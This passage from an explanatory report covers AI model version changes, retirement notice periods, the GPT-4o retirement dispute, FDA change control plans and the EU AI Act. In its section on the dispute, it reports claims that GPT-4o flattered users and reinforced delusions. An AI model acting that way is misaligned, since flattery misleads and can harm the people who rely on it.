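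A mirrored copy of OpenAI's documentation classes changes in model behaviour between snapshots as "backwards-compatible" and advises developers to pin a version and write their own tests. Developers could mistake this for compatibility in Bansal and colleagues' sense, where an update introduces no new errors, but OpenAI does not guarantee that.

Change logs help users work out whether a problem began with an update. Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code lists changes by version number, and version 2.1.251 let customers' own programs block or confirm a switch of model. But the video-game instruction came directly from Anthropic's servers, so a user could get it without installing a new version.

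### Notice before retirement

Users who stay on a fixed snapshot of a model avoid changes only until the developer withdraws it. OpenAI's policy, in a copy from November 2026, is to give at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models from its developer interface, and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days. The notice given in practice has varied widely.

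| Model and service | Announced | Withdrawal date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5, ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3, ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5, developer interface | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4o snapshots, developer interface | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
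| Claude Opus 4.5, developer interface | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

The three months' notice for the GPT-4o snapshots is half of OpenAI's stated minimum. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's list includes no reason for retiring these models. A user complained on the OpenAI community forum in October 2026 that the shutdown came without the required notice.

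Anthropic now gives less notice before retiring a model. It gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus in 2025, but only 60 to 62 days for every retirement it announced in 2026. It also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2, so customers can plan further ahead than the minimum notice period allows.

Notice of a replacement is most useful while both versions are available. Suppose a user tries five tasks a week on both versions, and the replacement makes new errors on 5 percent of her tasks. In 15 days she compares about ten tasks and has a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one new error. In 90 days she compares about 64, and the chance is 96 percent. She would still need to recognise the error and work out which other tasks it affects.

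### The dispute over old versions

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT for paying users in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, assured them they would get ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026). OpenAI (2026) said it later withdrew GPT-4o for good because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, newer models had gained some of its warmth, and retiring it let the company concentrate on the models most people use. Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1 percent could be about 100,000 people.

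The developers' most general argument for retiring models is cost. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. If every model had the same fixed cost, a model with 0.1 percent of the users would cost about a thousand times as much per user as one with all the others. However, OpenAI kept offering dated GPT-4o snapshots to developers after removing the model from ChatGPT, so the cost of running it is unlikely to fully explain the removal.

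The other argument for retiring a model is safety. *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI retired GPT-4o partly because it found the model's potential harms difficult to reduce. VentureBeat reports that one critic, Terre, believed training had made the model prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and saw users' devotion to it as a symptom of the problem. Devotion alone does not show that the model had this problem, since people also defend tools that suit their work.

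Users based their case on the work they had built around the old model and on OpenAI's assurances. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust" and objected that the company had not given the promised notice. Fifteen days' notice seems short, given that users had asked for more time to adapt. A developer in the forum thread *Deprecation of chat-gpt-4o-latest* asked OpenAI to keep the model until an equivalent existed and offered to pay more for it.

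Charging more for access to an old model could answer the objection about cost, but not the one about safety. OpenAI already accepts the idea in part, since it may sell some developers dedicated capacity to run a model after its shutdown date. Business and education customers also kept GPT-4o in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, according to an OpenAI help page, but ordinary subscribers got no such extension.

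Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model forces users to migrate and deprives researchers of a model they need for comparisons. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This allows later study but does not help users who need a retired model now.

### Medical AI in the United States

Makers of medical devices in the United States often need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they change a device significantly. A December 2022 law lets the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In December 2024, the agency issued final guidance on what such a plan should contain.

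Suppose a company sells software that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays and wants to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. The company writes a plan that describes the intended changes, the data and tests it will use, and the results a new version must achieve. The plan also assesses the risks of each change and of all the changes together. The company can release a new version under the plan, without another application, only if the version achieves those results. A change outside the plan, such as detecting another disease, would usually need a new application.

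Assessing changes together addresses a problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o, where changes that looked good individually did harm when combined. But a plan that sets only a minimum accuracy can still allow many new errors. Also setting a maximum rate of new errors could prevent this.

The FDA recommends that companies state in the labelling, including the user instructions, that the device uses AI and has an approved change plan, and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After each change, the company should revise the labelling to describe the change and the device's current performance. The law also lets the FDA require notification if a device does not work as intended under its plan. A doctor could therefore learn that a model had changed, but would learn that it had become worse for elderly patients only if the company reported results by age.

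### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act (2024) places its main duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must assess such a system before selling it and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, which is similar to the FDA's plans.

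The provider must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and must design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act does not prescribe a design for this, and the trials in the previous section give little reason to expect a general warning to be enough.

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In most cases, a system already on the market by then falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. Providers may therefore have a reason to leave old systems unchanged,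 which would avoid introducing new errors but leave existing ones uncorrected.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them instructions covering accuracy, known risks, planned changes and necessary software updates. It does not expressly require that each user be notified when the system changes, so whether a recruiter hears of an update may depend on her employer.

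Most everyday uses of chatbots are not high-risk, but providers must still make sure people know that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Developers of general-purpose models must also keep documentation up to date for the companies that build on those models. Neither duty requires anyone to tell chatbot users when the underlying model changes.
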